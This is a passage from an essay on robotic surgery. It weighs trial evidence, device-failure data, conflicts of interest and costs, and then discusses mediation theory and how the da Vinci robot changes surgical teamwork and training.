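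Each surgeon in ROLARR did both kinds of operation, which avoided the main weakness of the Brisbane trial, according to *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*. This design separates the effect of the method from that of the surgeon, but the comparison can still be biased if surgeons are better at one method. The typical patient's surgeon had done 91 laparoscopic operations of this kind and 50 robotic ones. Jayne and colleagues concluded that most of the surgeons were laparoscopic experts still learning the robot. In a preplanned additional analysis, the robot's advantage was greater for surgeons with more robotic experience, regardless of their laparoscopic experience.

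The REAL trial, run at 11 experienced Chinese centres, included only surgeons who had finished learning to use the robot. It was also larger, with 1,171 patients in the analysis, and was limited to cancers in the middle and lower rectum, where the robot should help most. According to the European Society of Coloproctology's summary, *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026), cancer came back in or near the pelvis within three years, the trial's main outcome, in 1.6% of robotic patients and 4.0% of laparoscopic patients. Robotic patients were also more likely to be alive and free of disease after three years (87.2% against 83.4%), and had better bladder, bowel and sexual function in the first six months. Overall survival did not differ significantly (94.7% against 93.0%).

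The early results had also favored the robot. BJS Academy's *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)* (2023) reported complications in 16.2% of robotic patients and 23.1% of laparoscopic patients. It called the trial the first real evidence that robotic surgery is better than laparoscopic surgery, which seems fair.

A difference of 2.4 percentage points means surgeons would have to operate on about 42 people with the robot to prevent one recurrence. That is worthwhile for a serious cancer, if the result holds elsewhere. In *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão (2026) favour the robot for these cancers, but only in centres with enough expertise and cases. They also concede that the evidence compares expert surgeons using each machine, and that nobody can fully separate the surgeon's effect from the robot's. REAL's investigators,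 quoted in Consultant360, wrote that the robot "could be the preferred choice" given more real-world data and better training.

Some real-world data from 2026 are mixed. *Short-term outcomes in robotic-assisted versus conventional laparoscopic surgery for rectal cancer*, a population-based study of nearly 6,000 patients, again found fewer conversions with the robot, 9.1% against 16.1%. But cancer at the outer edge of the specimen was about equally common in both groups, and surgeons removed the tissue in one complete piece less often when they used the robot. The patients were not randomised, so surgeons may have used the robot for harder cases. The benefit in REAL may also be partly due to the 11 centres.

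Combining the trials does not settle this. *Resection quality and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, a 2026 meta-analysis, included four randomised trials with 1,952 patients, about 60% of them from the REAL trial.

### Cervical cancer

The LACC trial is the clearest warning in this literature. By the time its results came out, surgeons were doing almost three quarters of radical hysterectomies for cervical cancer by keyhole methods. Patients bled less and went home sooner than after open surgery, and trials in cancer of the womb lining had found keyhole surgery just as effective.

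The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial of Minimally Invasive vs Open Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy* describes how Pedro Ramirez and colleagues assigned 631 women with early cervical cancer, at 33 centres worldwide, to open or minimally invasive surgery. In the minimally invasive group, 84.4% had laparoscopy and 15.6% had robotic surgery. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the open group were alive without disease, against 86.0% of the minimally invasive group. The researchers stopped the trial early. Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques* summarises the final analysis, in which overall survival was 96.2% with open surgery and 90.6% with minimally invasive surgery, or between five and six more deaths per hundred women in the minimally invasive group.

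Inexperience does not easily explain the result, because the centres had to show proficiency in keyhole surgery. *Controversies and Advances in the Personalized Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* lists several other possible causes, including tumour size and the uterine manipulator, a device surgeons use to move the womb during keyhole operations. The review also cites a study in which the keyhole share of these operations fell from 65% to 30% after LACC, so surgeons responded to the evidence.

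LACC is weaker evidence about robots in particular. NEJM Clinician reports that results were similar for laparoscopic and robotic surgery, but only about 50 women had robotic operations, too few to show much. Two later trials compare robotic with open surgery directly. *ROCC/GOG-3043* measures survival without disease after three years, and RACC measures it after five. RACC also requires surgeons to avoid the manipulator and to close the vagina before removing the womb. Its results were still pending when *Advances in Screening, Immunotherapy, Targeted Agents, and Precision Surgery in Cervical Cancer* appeared in January 2026.

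Observational data look more reassuring. In *SUCCOR 10 years*, 92% of women were alive ten years after minimally invasive surgery and 88% after open surgery, a difference that was not statistically significant. But surgeons in that study chose the method, probably favouring minimally invasive surgery for women with smaller tumours. Until results from the RACC and ROCC trials are available, the randomised result deserves more weight.

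LACC also bears on the dispute between the FDA and its critics over cancer surgery, because 30 days of follow-up could not have detected the harm it found. The instruments worked as intended and patients recovered quickly, but years later more of them had died than patients who had open surgery. Weighing benefits against harms therefore requires the right outcome measure and enough follow-up, and surgeons widely adopted keyhole hysterectomy before they had either.

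### Gallbladder removal

Surgeons had made a similar mistake before. Rosen and Edelman (2023), in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, recall that keyhole gallbladder removal spread quickly on the promise of less pain and shorter hospital stays, before anyone had proved it safe. Later studies found more injuries to the bile duct, the tube that carries bile from the liver to the gut. A severe injury can require major reconstructive surgery. The method improved and became standard, but the first patients had agreed to it without knowing the risk.

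Rosen and Edelman cite studies of the robotic version that found shorter hospital stays and no increase in bile duct injury, though at least one of them left out patients with acutely inflamed gallbladders, who are harder to operate on. In a much larger study published the same year, *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Stanley Kalata and colleagues examined the records of just over a million Medicare patients, most of them over 65. They found that bile duct injuries needing repair followed 0.7% of robotic operations and 0.2% of laparoscopic ones. When they used regional differences in robot use to correct for how patients were chosen for each operation, the risk was still roughly double with the robot.

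This was not a randomised trial, and the absolute risk of injury is small. But laparoscopic gallbladder removal is already quick and safe, so the robot can offer little benefit to offset the extra injuries. Surgeons also tend to learn the robot on simpler operations, so inexperience may account for some of the injuries.

### How much depends on who is operating

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose severe complications follow 60 in every 1,000 operations with the old method. With the robot, the figure is 45 for an experienced robotic surgeon and 80 for a learner. If learners do a share *p* of the robotic operations, the overall rate per 1,000 is

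45(1 − *p*) + 80*p* = 45 + 35*p*

The robot stops being better when 45 + 35*p* = 60, which makes *p* 15/35, or about 43%.

| Share of robotic operations done by learners | Severe complications per 1,000 (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 45 |
| 20% | 52 |
| 43% | 60, the same as the old method |
| 60% | 66 |
| 100% | 80 |

Surgeons' experience could be part of the reason REAL and ROLARR disagree, though the trials differ in other ways too. A trial that admitted only experienced surgeons would report 45 against 60, and its paper would recommend the robot, while a trial in which learners did 43% of the robotic operations would find no difference. Each result would be correct for the surgeons who took part. A hospital therefore can't predict its own results from a trial without knowing who will operate the robot, which depends on how many surgeons share the machine and how often new ones start.

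The average also hides how unevenly the risk is spread. When learners treat 20% of patients, robotic surgery leads to fewer complications overall, 52 per 1,000 patients against 60 with the old method. But the 200 in every 1,000 patients treated by learners face a risk of 80 per 1,000, a third higher than with the old method. The benefit goes to the other 800, and to later patients of the surgeons who practised on those 200. Surgeons can't become experienced unless some patients are treated by learners, and this was true long before robots. But the average can't be used to decide whether the added risk is fair to these particular patients, or what they should be told first.

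### Reports of device failures

Trials are too small to detect rare machine failures, so researchers studying them often turn to MAUDE, the FDA's database of reported problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions they learn of. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while surgeons and patients may report voluntarily.

MAUDE is useful for finding out that a kind of failure happens. If several hospitals report that the same instrument broke in the same way, the maker and the FDA have something to investigate. But MAUDE is a poor guide to how often a failure happens, because it does not record how many operations went well, and many failures are never reported to it. Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite evidence from Geiger and Hirschl that surgical teams frequently underreport complications and malfunctions. Reports may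 rise because the machines have become worse, but also because there are more operations or more publicity about the duty to report.

The database has already misled people. Di Paolo and colleagues, in a publication covered by the 2025 review, warned that 77% of adverse events with da Vinci systems were device-specific, meaning that the device was a significant cause. Haltaufderheide and colleagues rejected the claim because the reports behind it, from 2009 to 2012, include incidents during preparation for surgery. A robotic arm that fails a check before the first cut is a device problem but may harm nobody, so the 77% figure can't show how often the robot injures patients.

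In the same data, about 18% of incidents had moderate outcomes, 4% severe and 3% life-threatening. The reviewers thought it likely that the robot contributed to a considerable number of these. It may have, but the severity of an injury is not evidence of its cause. A patient can bleed heavily during a robotic operation for reasons unrelated to the robot.

Unlike MAUDE, a trial has a comparison group. In ROLARR, equipment failure was among the most common complications during surgery, yet the overall rate of such complications was 15.3% with the robot and 14.8% without it. However, ROLARR included only 236 robotic operations, so it could easily have missed a fault that injures one patient in a thousand, which reports to MAUDE could reveal.

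### Who pays for the evidence

Researchers who study surgical robots often have financial ties to the companies that make them, and they commonly fail to disclose those ties. Haltaufderheide and colleagues report that several publications found a correlation between such ties and more favourable results, or a tendency to overinterpret results and exaggerate claims. Their table lists conflicts of interest as unclear for 30 of the 66 publications they included.

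A correlation of this kind can have innocent explanations as well as worrying ones. Companies may seek out surgeons who already get good results with the robot, and those surgeons may then publish them. According to the review, the interpretation of these findings is disputed. Still, readers who can't tell whether a favorable report reflects a surgeon's enthusiasm or a company's influence have reason to give more weight to independently funded trials. Public bodies in the UK funded ROLARR and a cancer charity funded the Brisbane trial. Neither trial found a clear advantage for the robot in its main functional or surgical outcomes, though two trials are too few to establish a pattern.

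### What the robot costs

Robotic operations usually cost more. In ROLARR, Jayne and colleagues found that care for 190 British and American patients cost an average of $13,668 with the robot and $12,556 with laparoscopy. The difference of about $1,100 came mainly from longer use of the operating room and more expensive instruments.

It left out the cost of the robot itself. They assumed that a robot would cost $1.55 million, need $125,000 of maintenance a year and last seven years, for a total of $2.425 million. At the average rate of use at the time, it would be used in about 1,500 operations over those seven years, adding $1,611 to the cost of each. They concluded that robotic rectal surgery did not appear to be justified, given equivalent results.

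Both halves of that conclusion are now less certain. Each machine is now used more often, and at roughly 300 operations per machine in 2025, the same price and maintenance would add about $1,170 per operation. If REAL's findings are correct, the results are also not equivalent. Adding the two sums gives about $2,300 per operation. With 42 robotic operations for each recurrence prevented, that is a little under $100,000 per recurrence prevented. This estimate is rough because it combines a benefit measured in China with British and American costs, and it ignores the savings from not treating the recurrence.

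A Spanish trial called ROBOCOSTES compared costs and benefits more directly. Silva-Vaz and colleagues report that robotic rectal surgery cost about €920 more per patient but gave patients more quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long people live with how healthy they are. The trial's investigators judged the robot cost-effective in Spain. A health service that pays more for instruments or less for hospital beds might reach the opposite conclusion.

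Money and operating time spent on the robot also can't be spent on other things. Rosen and Edelman point out that when a surgeon uses a scarce robot for an operation that laparoscopy would do equally well, a patient who could have benefited from the robot may have to go without it. Trials don't measure that harm because the patient was never enrolled.

### What the trials leave out

None of these trials had a main outcome that measured how the surgical team communicated, how much of the operation a trainee did, whether patients understood what the robot was, or what happens to surgeons' ability to operate without it. The case for the relational view rests largely on effects like these.

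A defender of the instrumental view can reasonably reply that researchers could measure these effects. They could record how often the assistant speaks up, count trainees' minutes at the console, quiz patients before the operation, and test surgeons' open technique every year. Many studies of rectal surgery once omitted sexual function too, and researchers added it when they saw that it mattered to patients. The defender would conclude that the relational view has identified some neglected outcomes, which should be weighed with the others.

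Lost skill and changed habits would be hard to measure in a trial, because trials assign patients one at a time and these effects reach a whole department, including patients who never have robotic surgery. If surgeons who use the robot most of the week slowly got worse at laparoscopy, then in a trial like ROLARR, where the same surgeons do both, the laparoscopic patients would do worse and this harm would make the robot look better. Researchers could avoid this problem by assigning whole hospitals to adopt the robot at different times and following them for years, but most large hospitals in rich countries already have a robot.

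Weighing benefits against harms also requires deciding which of the two a change is. If the assistant speaks less during a robotic operation, the work may be going smoothly, or nobody may dare to interrupt. Someone has to decide what good teamwork is before counting the change either way. Ordinary outcomes require similar judgments. No trial can determine how much bladder control is worth giving up for a lower chance of recurrence, so patients and health services still have to choose.

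Patients' understanding is the hardest case for the reply. A woman might agree to a robotic hysterectomy because she believes the machine operates by itself and never makes mistakes, and then recover perfectly. A researcher could still count her misunderstanding as a harm and include it in the weighing. But her health did not suffer, so the only reason to count it is that she was entitled to know what she was agreeing to. A defender who counts it for that reason can keep weighing benefits against harms, but must accept that health outcomes are not all there is to weigh.

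## What does it mean to say that a surgical robot mediates?

Supporters of the relational view have to explain what a robot does to an operation besides carrying out the surgeon's movements. The most developed explanation comes from mediation theory, which studies how technologies shape what their users perceive and do. The philosopher Don Ihde laid its foundations in *Technics and Praxis* (1979) and *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), and Peter-Paul Verbeek later turned it into an approach to ethics.

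One of Ihde's early examples was a dentist's probe. Through the thin steel hook, a dentist can feel a crack in a tooth that a fingertip would miss, but can't feel that the tooth is warm and wet. The same piece of steel causes both effects. Ihde thought every technology amplifies one part of an experience and reduces another in this way, and that people tend to notice the gain and forget the loss.

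Ihde distinguished four ways in which people relate to technologies:

- **Embodiment:** the person perceives the world through the technology and hardly notices it, as with glasses. Ihde wrote this as (I–technology) → world.
- **Hermeneutic** (from the Greek for "interpret"): the person reads the technology to find out about the world. A thermometer shows that it is cold outside without making anyone feel cold. Ihde wrote this as I → (technology–world).
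- **Alterity** ("otherness"): the person deals with the technology itself, almost as if it were someone else, as with a cash machine. This is I → technology (–world).
- **Background:** the technology shapes the situation while nobody attends to it, as central heating does.

The brackets group what the user experiences together. Someone wearing glasses looks through them at the street, while someone reading a thermometer looks at the thermometer to learn how warm the street is.

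Verbeek added that technologies affect action, encouraging some actions and discouraging others, as a speed bump discourages fast driving. His best-known example is ultrasound in pregnancy. The scan shows the fetus as a separate being with measurements that may be normal or abnormal. The fetus becomes a possible patient, and the parents now have a decision to make. On Verbeek's account, the scan therefore changes the relationships between the people involved as well as informing them.

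### The four relations in the operating room

Neither Ihde's scheme nor Verbeek's additions were about surgical robots, but the scheme can be applied to the people around one.

| Relation | Console surgeon | Bedside nurse | Patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embodiment | Moves the forceps without thinking about the hand controllers | Feels tissue through a hand-held grasper or suction tube | None, since the patient doesn't perceive or act through the robot |
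| Hermeneutic | Judges the pull on a thread by how far the tissue stretches on the screen | Follows the operation on a monitor and reads the robot's status messages | May learn from a recording what happened |
| Alterity | Turns to the machine itself when it stops with a fault | Keeps clear of arms that someone else is moving | Wonders beforehand whether "the robot" is any good |
| Background | Relies on the tremor filter without noticing it | Works around a cart that fills the space beside the table | Lies asleep in a position that suits the machine |

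These relations depend on the user as well as the machine. A surgeon new to the robot has to think about which pedal does what, and stops noticing the controllers only with practice. A podcast from Linnaeus University, about a 2025 article by Merdin-Uygur and colleagues, describes surgeons who feel the robot as an extension of their body. It links this feeling to greater precision, but also to a risk of trusting the machine too much. The risk is plausible, because people rarely check something they have stopped noticing.

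The nurse's column shows that the surgeon usually can't feel the tissue, but the assistant, who holds an ordinary keyhole instrument, can. The robot therefore shifts some of the sense of touch from the surgeon to a person who usually has less authority to decide what to do about what they feel.

The patient's column has little in it because Ihde described technologies from the user's side, and the patient isn't using the robot. Verbeek's ultrasound example is more helpful because it concerns how a technology makes someone appear to others. To the surgeon at the console, the patient appears as a bright, magnified area of tissue with no face. But surgeons also cover most of the patient with drapes in open surgery, so the two kinds of surgery differ only in degree in this respect.

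### The robot as a "physical mediator"

De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues (2021), in *What makes AI ‘intelligent’ and ‘caring’?*, call the da Vinci a "physical mediator" between surgeon and patient. They argue that the robot touches the patient's tissue throughout the procedure, so it has its own physical relation with the patient, and the surgeon relates to the patient through the robot.

For this reason they class the da Vinci as an "active" surgical robot, though they accept that its autonomy is low. Yang and colleagues put the same kind of machine at level 0, the bottom of their scale. The two classifications are compatible because the first is based on how closely the robot takes part in the essential work, and the second on how much it decides for itself.

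The second step concerns touch. De Togni and colleagues write that the surgeon feels pressure and force through haptic feedback, so the robot's actions are intertwined with both the surgeon's body and the patient's. They infer that the boundaries between human and machine become entangled. The surgeon and the robot also depend on each other, since the robot may make the surgeon more accurate but can do nothing without the surgeon's bodily knowledge. They argue that all this may change trust and accountability. Their paper is conceptual, and they call for detailed empirical research.

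### Which da Vincis have force feedback?

The claim about haptic feedback was wrong when De Togni and colleagues made it. According to Fierce Biotech's *Intuitive’s da Vinci 5 robot bound for Europe after CE Mark approval*, the da Vinci 5 is Intuitive's first multiport system with force feedback, and it came out three years after their paper. The X and Xi models, which most surgeons were using, don't have it, and researchers who have observed robotic operations also report the loss of touch. Haltaufderheide and colleagues make the same claim, citing De Togni and colleagues' paper as their source. The claim would have been more accurate for Senhance, which does have force feedback.

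Even on the da Vinci 5, force feedback requires special instruments, which Intuitive (2024) described as optional. The FDA cleared these instruments in 2024 for the same operations as the Xi, except those on children and on the heart. Surgeons also may not use the force-sensing needle driver for stitching during hysterectomies or fibroid removals. In January 2026, the FDA cleared the da Vinci 5 for some heart operations (Intuitive, *Da Vinci 5 Cleared for Cardiac Procedures*, 2026), but only with instruments that lack force feedback.

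Supply was another constraint, because hospitals could at first use each instrument only six times. By May, Intuitive (2026) had raised the maximum for most instruments to 15 uses.

Intuitive (2025) advertised "Force Feedback enabled technology" when the da Vinci 5 was certified in Europe, but the instruments needed for force feedback were not certified there until September 2026, according to APA-OTS's *Intuitive bringt Innovationen für das da Vinci 5 System in Europa voran* (2026). In China, the whole system was still awaiting approval in November 2026, according to Wiedza o Chinach's *Da Vinci 5 pokazany w Szanghaju* (2026).

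Force feedback is still rare. By Intuitive's count in spring 2026, hospitals in ten countries had installed more than 1,400 da Vinci 5 systems, about one in eight da Vincis. Surgeons had used them for about 380,000 operations. Even if all of these had used force feedback, they would make up less than 2% of all da Vinci operations to date.

### What the correction changes

The first step of De Togni and colleagues' argument holds, because the robot touches the patient and the surgeon works through it. But the second step was that touch runs in both directions and joins two bodies, and that wasn't true, at least of the machines they were describing. The surgeon got a better picture but could no longer feel the tissue by hand.

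In Ihde's terms, that is both a reduction and an amplification, and it is arguably a clearer case of mediation than the one De Togni and colleagues had in mind. They make a similar point in the same paper about pathologists who work from digital slides and lose contact with the tissue.

But the correction changes which ethical questions matter. If the robot takes away touch, ethicists need to ask whether surgeons pull too hard, how long they need to learn to judge force by eye, and what patients should know about it. These are more ordinary questions than what becomes of the boundary between the surgeon's body and the machine, which ethicists would need to ask if the robot merged the two. Someone who holds the instrumental view can ask the ordinary questions too, so the corrected argument, though better supported by the facts, gives less reason to think that only the relational view can deal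 with them.

There is some evidence that the missing sensation affects what surgeons do. In preclinical tests, Intuitive found that surgeons put up to 43% less force on tissue when they had force feedback, though this is the maker's own figure and a best case. It is less clear whether patients benefit. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Intuitive Announces da Vinci 5 Innovations in Europe* reproduces a company statement that a "growing body of real-world evidence" points to gentler surgery and potentially better outcomes. Four of the six references it gives are conference presentations.

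The da Vinci 5 also gives the surgeon a different sense of touch from that of open surgery. Its sensors measure push, pull and sideways force about 1,000 times a second, and the hand controllers reproduce these forces for the surgeon. The screen can also show the force on a gauge like a speedometer, and the surgeon can review the figures after the operation. The surgeon can therefore feel a pull on a thread in the hand, which is an embodiment relation, and read the same pull on the gauge, which is a hermeneutic relation. In open surgery, the surgeon has no gauge but can feel warmth and texture.

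### Hybrid action

Haltaufderheide and colleagues also rely on a 2019 paper by the roboticist Jochen Steil and colleagues from surgery, hospital information systems, law and ethics. Steil and colleagues object to the maker's description of the da Vinci as a remote-controlled tool that the surgeon alone fully controls at all times. They accept that this description makes it easy to say who is responsible, but they think it leaves out too much of what happens in the operating room.

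As an alternative, Steil and colleagues propose "hybrid action", in which a team and a machine act together continuously and their contributions are hard to separate. They contrast it with the usual scales of autonomy, which are based on how tasks are divided between human and machine. These scales treat the two as separate workers, and Steil and colleagues think that even terms like "shared autonomy" imply this separation. Such a division doesn't fit a robot that guides or corrects a movement while the surgeon is making it, because neither hands the task over to the other.

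A simple formula shows the problem. Call the movement of the surgeon's hand *h* and the tremor filter *F*. At a scaling of three to one, the instrument's tip moves by

*F*(*h*) / 3

The tip's movement isn't a sum of a human part and a machine part, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it was the robot's. Engineers can still record the movements of the hand and the tip and compare them to see exactly what the software did to a given movement. But they can't tell from the recording how the surgeon would have moved without the software, because the surgeon watches the tip and keeps adjusting the hand movement *h* in response.

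Still, the autonomy scale may be less at fault than the way people use it. It measures how much decision-making is automated, and a device that automates none can still have a large influence. A staircase has no autonomy, yet it keeps people in wheelchairs out of a building. Level 0 accurately describes a da Vinci, but it doesn't mean that the machine makes no difference. Steil and colleagues are right that people make this mistake when they treat assistance as unproblematic so long as a human sets the goals.

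The rest of Steil and colleagues' case is about information. An X-ray machine produces a picture for someone to look at, whereas a surgical robot is part of a network of displays and records that the whole team relies on. It also collects data about how the surgeon works as well as about the patient. They expect hospitals to use this data to score surgeons automatically, and perhaps to pay them by results. They worry that these systems will set standards nobody has agreed to and leave less tolerance for beginners' mistakes. The force figures that da Vinci 5 surgeons can now review are a small step in this direction, though Surgical Robotics Technology presents them as a way for surgeons to refine their own technique. Much of the 2019 argument concerns systems more capable than the da Vinci, so it is stronger as a forecast than as an account of robotic surgery at the time.

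### Reverse adoption

The philosopher John Sullins (2014) warned of "reverse adoption", in which people change their norms, practices and relations to meet a device's functional needs. This reverses the usual expectation that a device will adapt to its users. Haltaufderheide and colleagues, who report his argument, say this would be wrong because people who used to set the goals would become a means of keeping the machine running, which they describe as a degradation of human autonomy.

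One of the review's examples is a shift in the burden of proof. A surgeon who wants to do something other than what a machine suggests may have to justify a choice that nobody would have questioned before. This could happen even without a rule that surgeons must obey the machine, if the hospital asks questions only when they depart from its suggestions.

Patients may also have to adapt to the robot, for example by lying at an unusual angle to accommodate it. The review cites Angelos's point that robotic procedures can carry specific risks from how the team positions the patient and where the instruments enter the body.

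But every tool requires some adaptation, and most of it is harmless. Surgeons spend years learning to use a scalpel, and nobody thinks they are serving it. Tilting a patient head-down for pelvic surgery moves the bowel out of the way so the surgeon can see better, which may be worth the risk. It would be different if a surgeon chose a robotic operation mainly because the hospital wanted its machine used.

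"Serving the device" is also slightly misleading, because a device has no interests. When people adapt in ways that are worse for the patient, someone else usually gains, such as a hospital that needs to recover its costs or a company that sells instruments. A better test for harmful reverse adoption is probably whether the team would still make the change if it cared only about the patient and knew what the change involved.

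### Moral status and care ethics

Philosophers also use "relational" for a different claim about robots. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel argue that a robot's moral standing, meaning whether people can owe it anything, doesn't depend only on properties such as consciousness. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, sets out their reasons. Philosophers don't agree on what consciousness is, and even if they did, it would be hard to detect in others. How people treat a robot also depends largely on their relationship with it. Owners of the robotic dog AIBO held funerals when their machines broke down, and soldiers have risked their lives for bomb-disposal robots they knew were only machines.

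Mediation theory is about what happens between people when a machine stands between them. One can accept it and still think that nobody owes a da Vinci robot anything. De Togni and colleagues treat machines with genuine moral agency as science fiction and say that researchers should study the human and machine together. Steil and colleagues are less clear, since they ask which moral status, if any, robots should have. Phrases like "new player" also blur the distinction between mediating and having moral status. But a critic who finds robot rights absurd has not yet given a reason to reject mediation theory.

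The same philosopher can also work on both questions. In *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*, Coeckelbergh (2021) explicitly sets moral status aside. He rejects both "naïve instrumentalism", which treats robots as mere tools, and "uncritical posthumanism", which welcomes them as near-persons. He holds that robots are instruments, but that calling them *mere* instruments ignores the human meanings and relations involved in making and using them. This position is close to the relational view of surgical robots and doesn't require treating the robot as a companion.

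Care ethics is closer to mediation theory. In *Designing Robots for Care* (2013), Aimee van Wynsberghe starts with four elements of good care drawn from the political theorist Joan Tronto: attentiveness to a person's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the person reacts. She then asks how a given robot would affect each element in a specific practice, such as lifting a patient out of bed. Mediation theory doesn't start with such a list. It can show that a robot changes what a nurse notices, and care ethics adds a reason to be concerned if the nurse notices less.

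### A scalpel mediates too

If Ihde is right that every technology amplifies and reduces, then calling a surgical robot a mediator doesn't distinguish it from a scalpel or a pair of glasses. A defender of the instrumental view can agree that the robot mediates, as all tools do, without changing their position.

Supporters of mediation theory can accept that everything mediates and still find it useful to know how a particular thing does so, just as it is useful to know how much a thing weighs even though everything has a weight. The useful claims are specific. The robot magnifies the surgeon's view, removes most of the surgeon's sense of touch, leaves some sense of touch with the assistant, and seats the surgeon away from the table. None of this is true of a scalpel, and some of these effects would be easy to miss without looking for losses as well as gains.

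A second reply is that people have more control over how a robot mediates than over how a scalpel does. A scalpel carries the tissue's resistance to the surgeon's fingers whether or not anyone intended it to. With a da Vinci, the surgeon feels that resistance only if engineers built a sensor, a regulator cleared it and the hospital paid for the optional instrument. Each of them could have decided otherwise, so it is fair to ask them for reasons. I think this is the better reply, but it doesn't refute the instrumental view, whose supporters can also ask why a hospital bought one tool and not another.

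Specific claims also need specific evidence, and Miller's worry about relying on descriptions of experience applies here. *Humanization of Surgical Care in the Robotic Age*, a 2026 review that treats surgeon, patient and technology as a triangle, concludes that robots change human interactions in ways that their technical advantages can't fully explain. But it acknowledges that much of the evidence is observational, qualitative or from surveys.

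### Which changes are good?

The other objection is that a description of mediation isn't enough to judge whether the changes are good or bad. A surgeon who sees more and feels less may operate better or worse, and Ihde's four relations don't determine which.

Verbeek replies that nobody can judge a change they haven't noticed, so the description has to come first. He also thinks that people can't entirely escape the influence of technology, but they can study how a device is likely to affect them and then change its design or the way they use it. This sensibly explains what mediation theory is for, but it still doesn't supply a standard for judging those effects. Ethicists have to take one from elsewhere, such as care ethics, the four principles of medical ethics or the professional duties of surgeons.

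A new function of the da Vinci 5 shows how the two parts fit together. Surgical Robotics Technology reports that surgeons will be able to use the console to start removing an instrument, which the company expects to give them more autonomy and make instrument exchanges safer. Surgeons may then have less need to speak to the nurse at the bedside first. Mediation theory draws attention to that conversation, which is easy to overlook in a list of technical improvements. If the nurse only ever said "ready", losing it saves the team a few seconds, but if the nurse sometimes saw that the instrument was still holding tissue, the patient loses a safety check.

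## How does the robot change teamwork and surgical training?

Several groups of researchers have spent months in operating rooms, watching teams work and interviewing them, to learn what exchanges such as a nurse's "ready" do. The design of a console can't show whether such an exchange ever prevents an injury. The fieldwork is good at showing how work changes and why, but it covers few hospitals, so it can't establish how common a change is elsewhere. Watching an operation also rarely reveals how the patient fares afterwards.

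### Making up for lost senses

Drawing on a 25-month field study of the da Vinci, Sergeeva, Faraj and Huysman (2020) found in *Losing Touch* that surgeons gained some abilities and lost others in sight, hearing, touch and dexterity, much as mediation theory would predict. The rest of the team then adapted. People stood in different places, divided tasks differently and came to depend on one another for things they had once perceived themselves.

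In *Sensing (Co)operations*, Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues (2019) describe this dependence in more detail. Over 14 months they observed 31 operations at two American teaching hospitals, 16 with a da Vinci and 15 without. They stayed with the nurses from when the room was empty until it was clean again, so they saw much that a surgeon at the console would miss.

A surgeon at the console misses much of what happens around the patient. In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, Matt Beane, who studies how people learn skills at work, gives the example of a robot arm hitting the patient's head. In open surgery the surgeon would notice such a blow at once, but at the console the surgeon won't know unless someone speaks up.

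In the hospitals Cheatle and colleagues visited, that was mainly the job of a nurse trained as a first assistant. He told them that he kept "one eye on the robot, one on the screen" and listened for a change in pitch from the anaesthetic monitors. Intuitive's representatives described the people at the bedside as the surgeon's eyes, ears and, when needed, hands. This description gives the surgeon less control than the one Steil and colleagues attributed to the company.

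In one operation, the surgeon complained that the picture in his right eye was blurred, while the monitors around the room showed a sharp image. Nobody else could see the problem until he sent his own video signal to the monitors. The assistant took the camera out and wiped it, and the team later warmed it, but it fogged again each time. The surgeon left the console and walked over to the table. Finally the assistant found a kink in a tube on the machine that pumps gas into the abdomen, and the picture cleared. Until then, the surgeon had full control of the instruments but couldn't use them safely.

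Surgeons using the robot replace touch mostly with sight. They watch how much smoke rises, how far tissue stretches before it tears, and whether a stitch has begun to ooze liquid, which one surgeon took as a sign that it was tight enough. Intuitive's representatives said that experienced surgeons swear they can feel the tissue. Some surgeons Cheatle and colleagues interviewed disagreed. One compared the robot to a video game in which you see everything perfectly and feel nothing, and also missed the sound of tissue being cut. Another checked by hand after the robotic work, stretching the cut open with two fingers, pulling the stitched tissue gently outward and rolling it in both hands before letting the team close.

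The magnified, three-dimensional picture lets surgeons do finer work, but it takes some learning. Surgeons spoke of "getting lost" inside the patient at the new scale. One had done between 7,000 and 8,000 open hysterectomies and could find his way by feel, but he remembered his early robotic operations as hard. He admitted that a surgeon's learning "is not good for the patient", but added that surgeons make the same kinds of mistake when they learn open surgery.

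### New jobs at the bedside

When a surgeon operates with a robot, the staff beside the patient do less manual work but have to tell the surgeon more. In ordinary keyhole surgery, an assistant holds the camera and pulls tissue out of the way. With a da Vinci robot, the surgeon can do both from the console. Instruments also need changing less often, so the scrub practitioner, who keeps them sterile and hands them over, has less to do.

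Randell, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2021), in *How do team experience and relationships shape new divisions of labour*, studied these changes in British bowel surgery. They interviewed staff at nine hospitals, then spent 244 hours at four of them observing 32 operations, 21 of which used the robot. The assistant's role had become less clearly defined. Two of the four hospitals filled it mainly with operating department practitioners, who are theatre staff without a medical degree, and the other two used junior doctors or surgical trainees.

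During one operation, the assistant was a junior doctor new to both bowel surgery and the robot, while the scrub practitioner knew both. While the surgeon sat at the console, the practitioner explained to the doctor how the suction worked and, at the surgeon's request, how to use a locking clip. The practitioner and a colleague then guided the doctor as she practised with a clip. A surgeon standing at the table could have shown the doctor directly. Instead, the practitioner taught her while also doing her own job, although scrub practitioners usually rank below doctors in the operating room.

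Nurses can gain from such changes. *What Robotic Surgery Reveals About Organizational Change*, Fadden's article based on the 25-month study, describes trainee surgeons moving away from the patient to gather round the console. Nurses took the space they left and learned surgical tasks that needed new skills. Some became "robotic surgical nurses", a new specialism. The anaesthetist's job grew too, because somebody had to watch over the whole patient and plan for emergencies while the surgeon was across the room.

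The new specialism of robotic surgical nursing may not last. In interviews for *Robotic surgical nurses' perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025), nurses generally welcomed AI as a supportive tool but worried that it might overshadow their professional roles.

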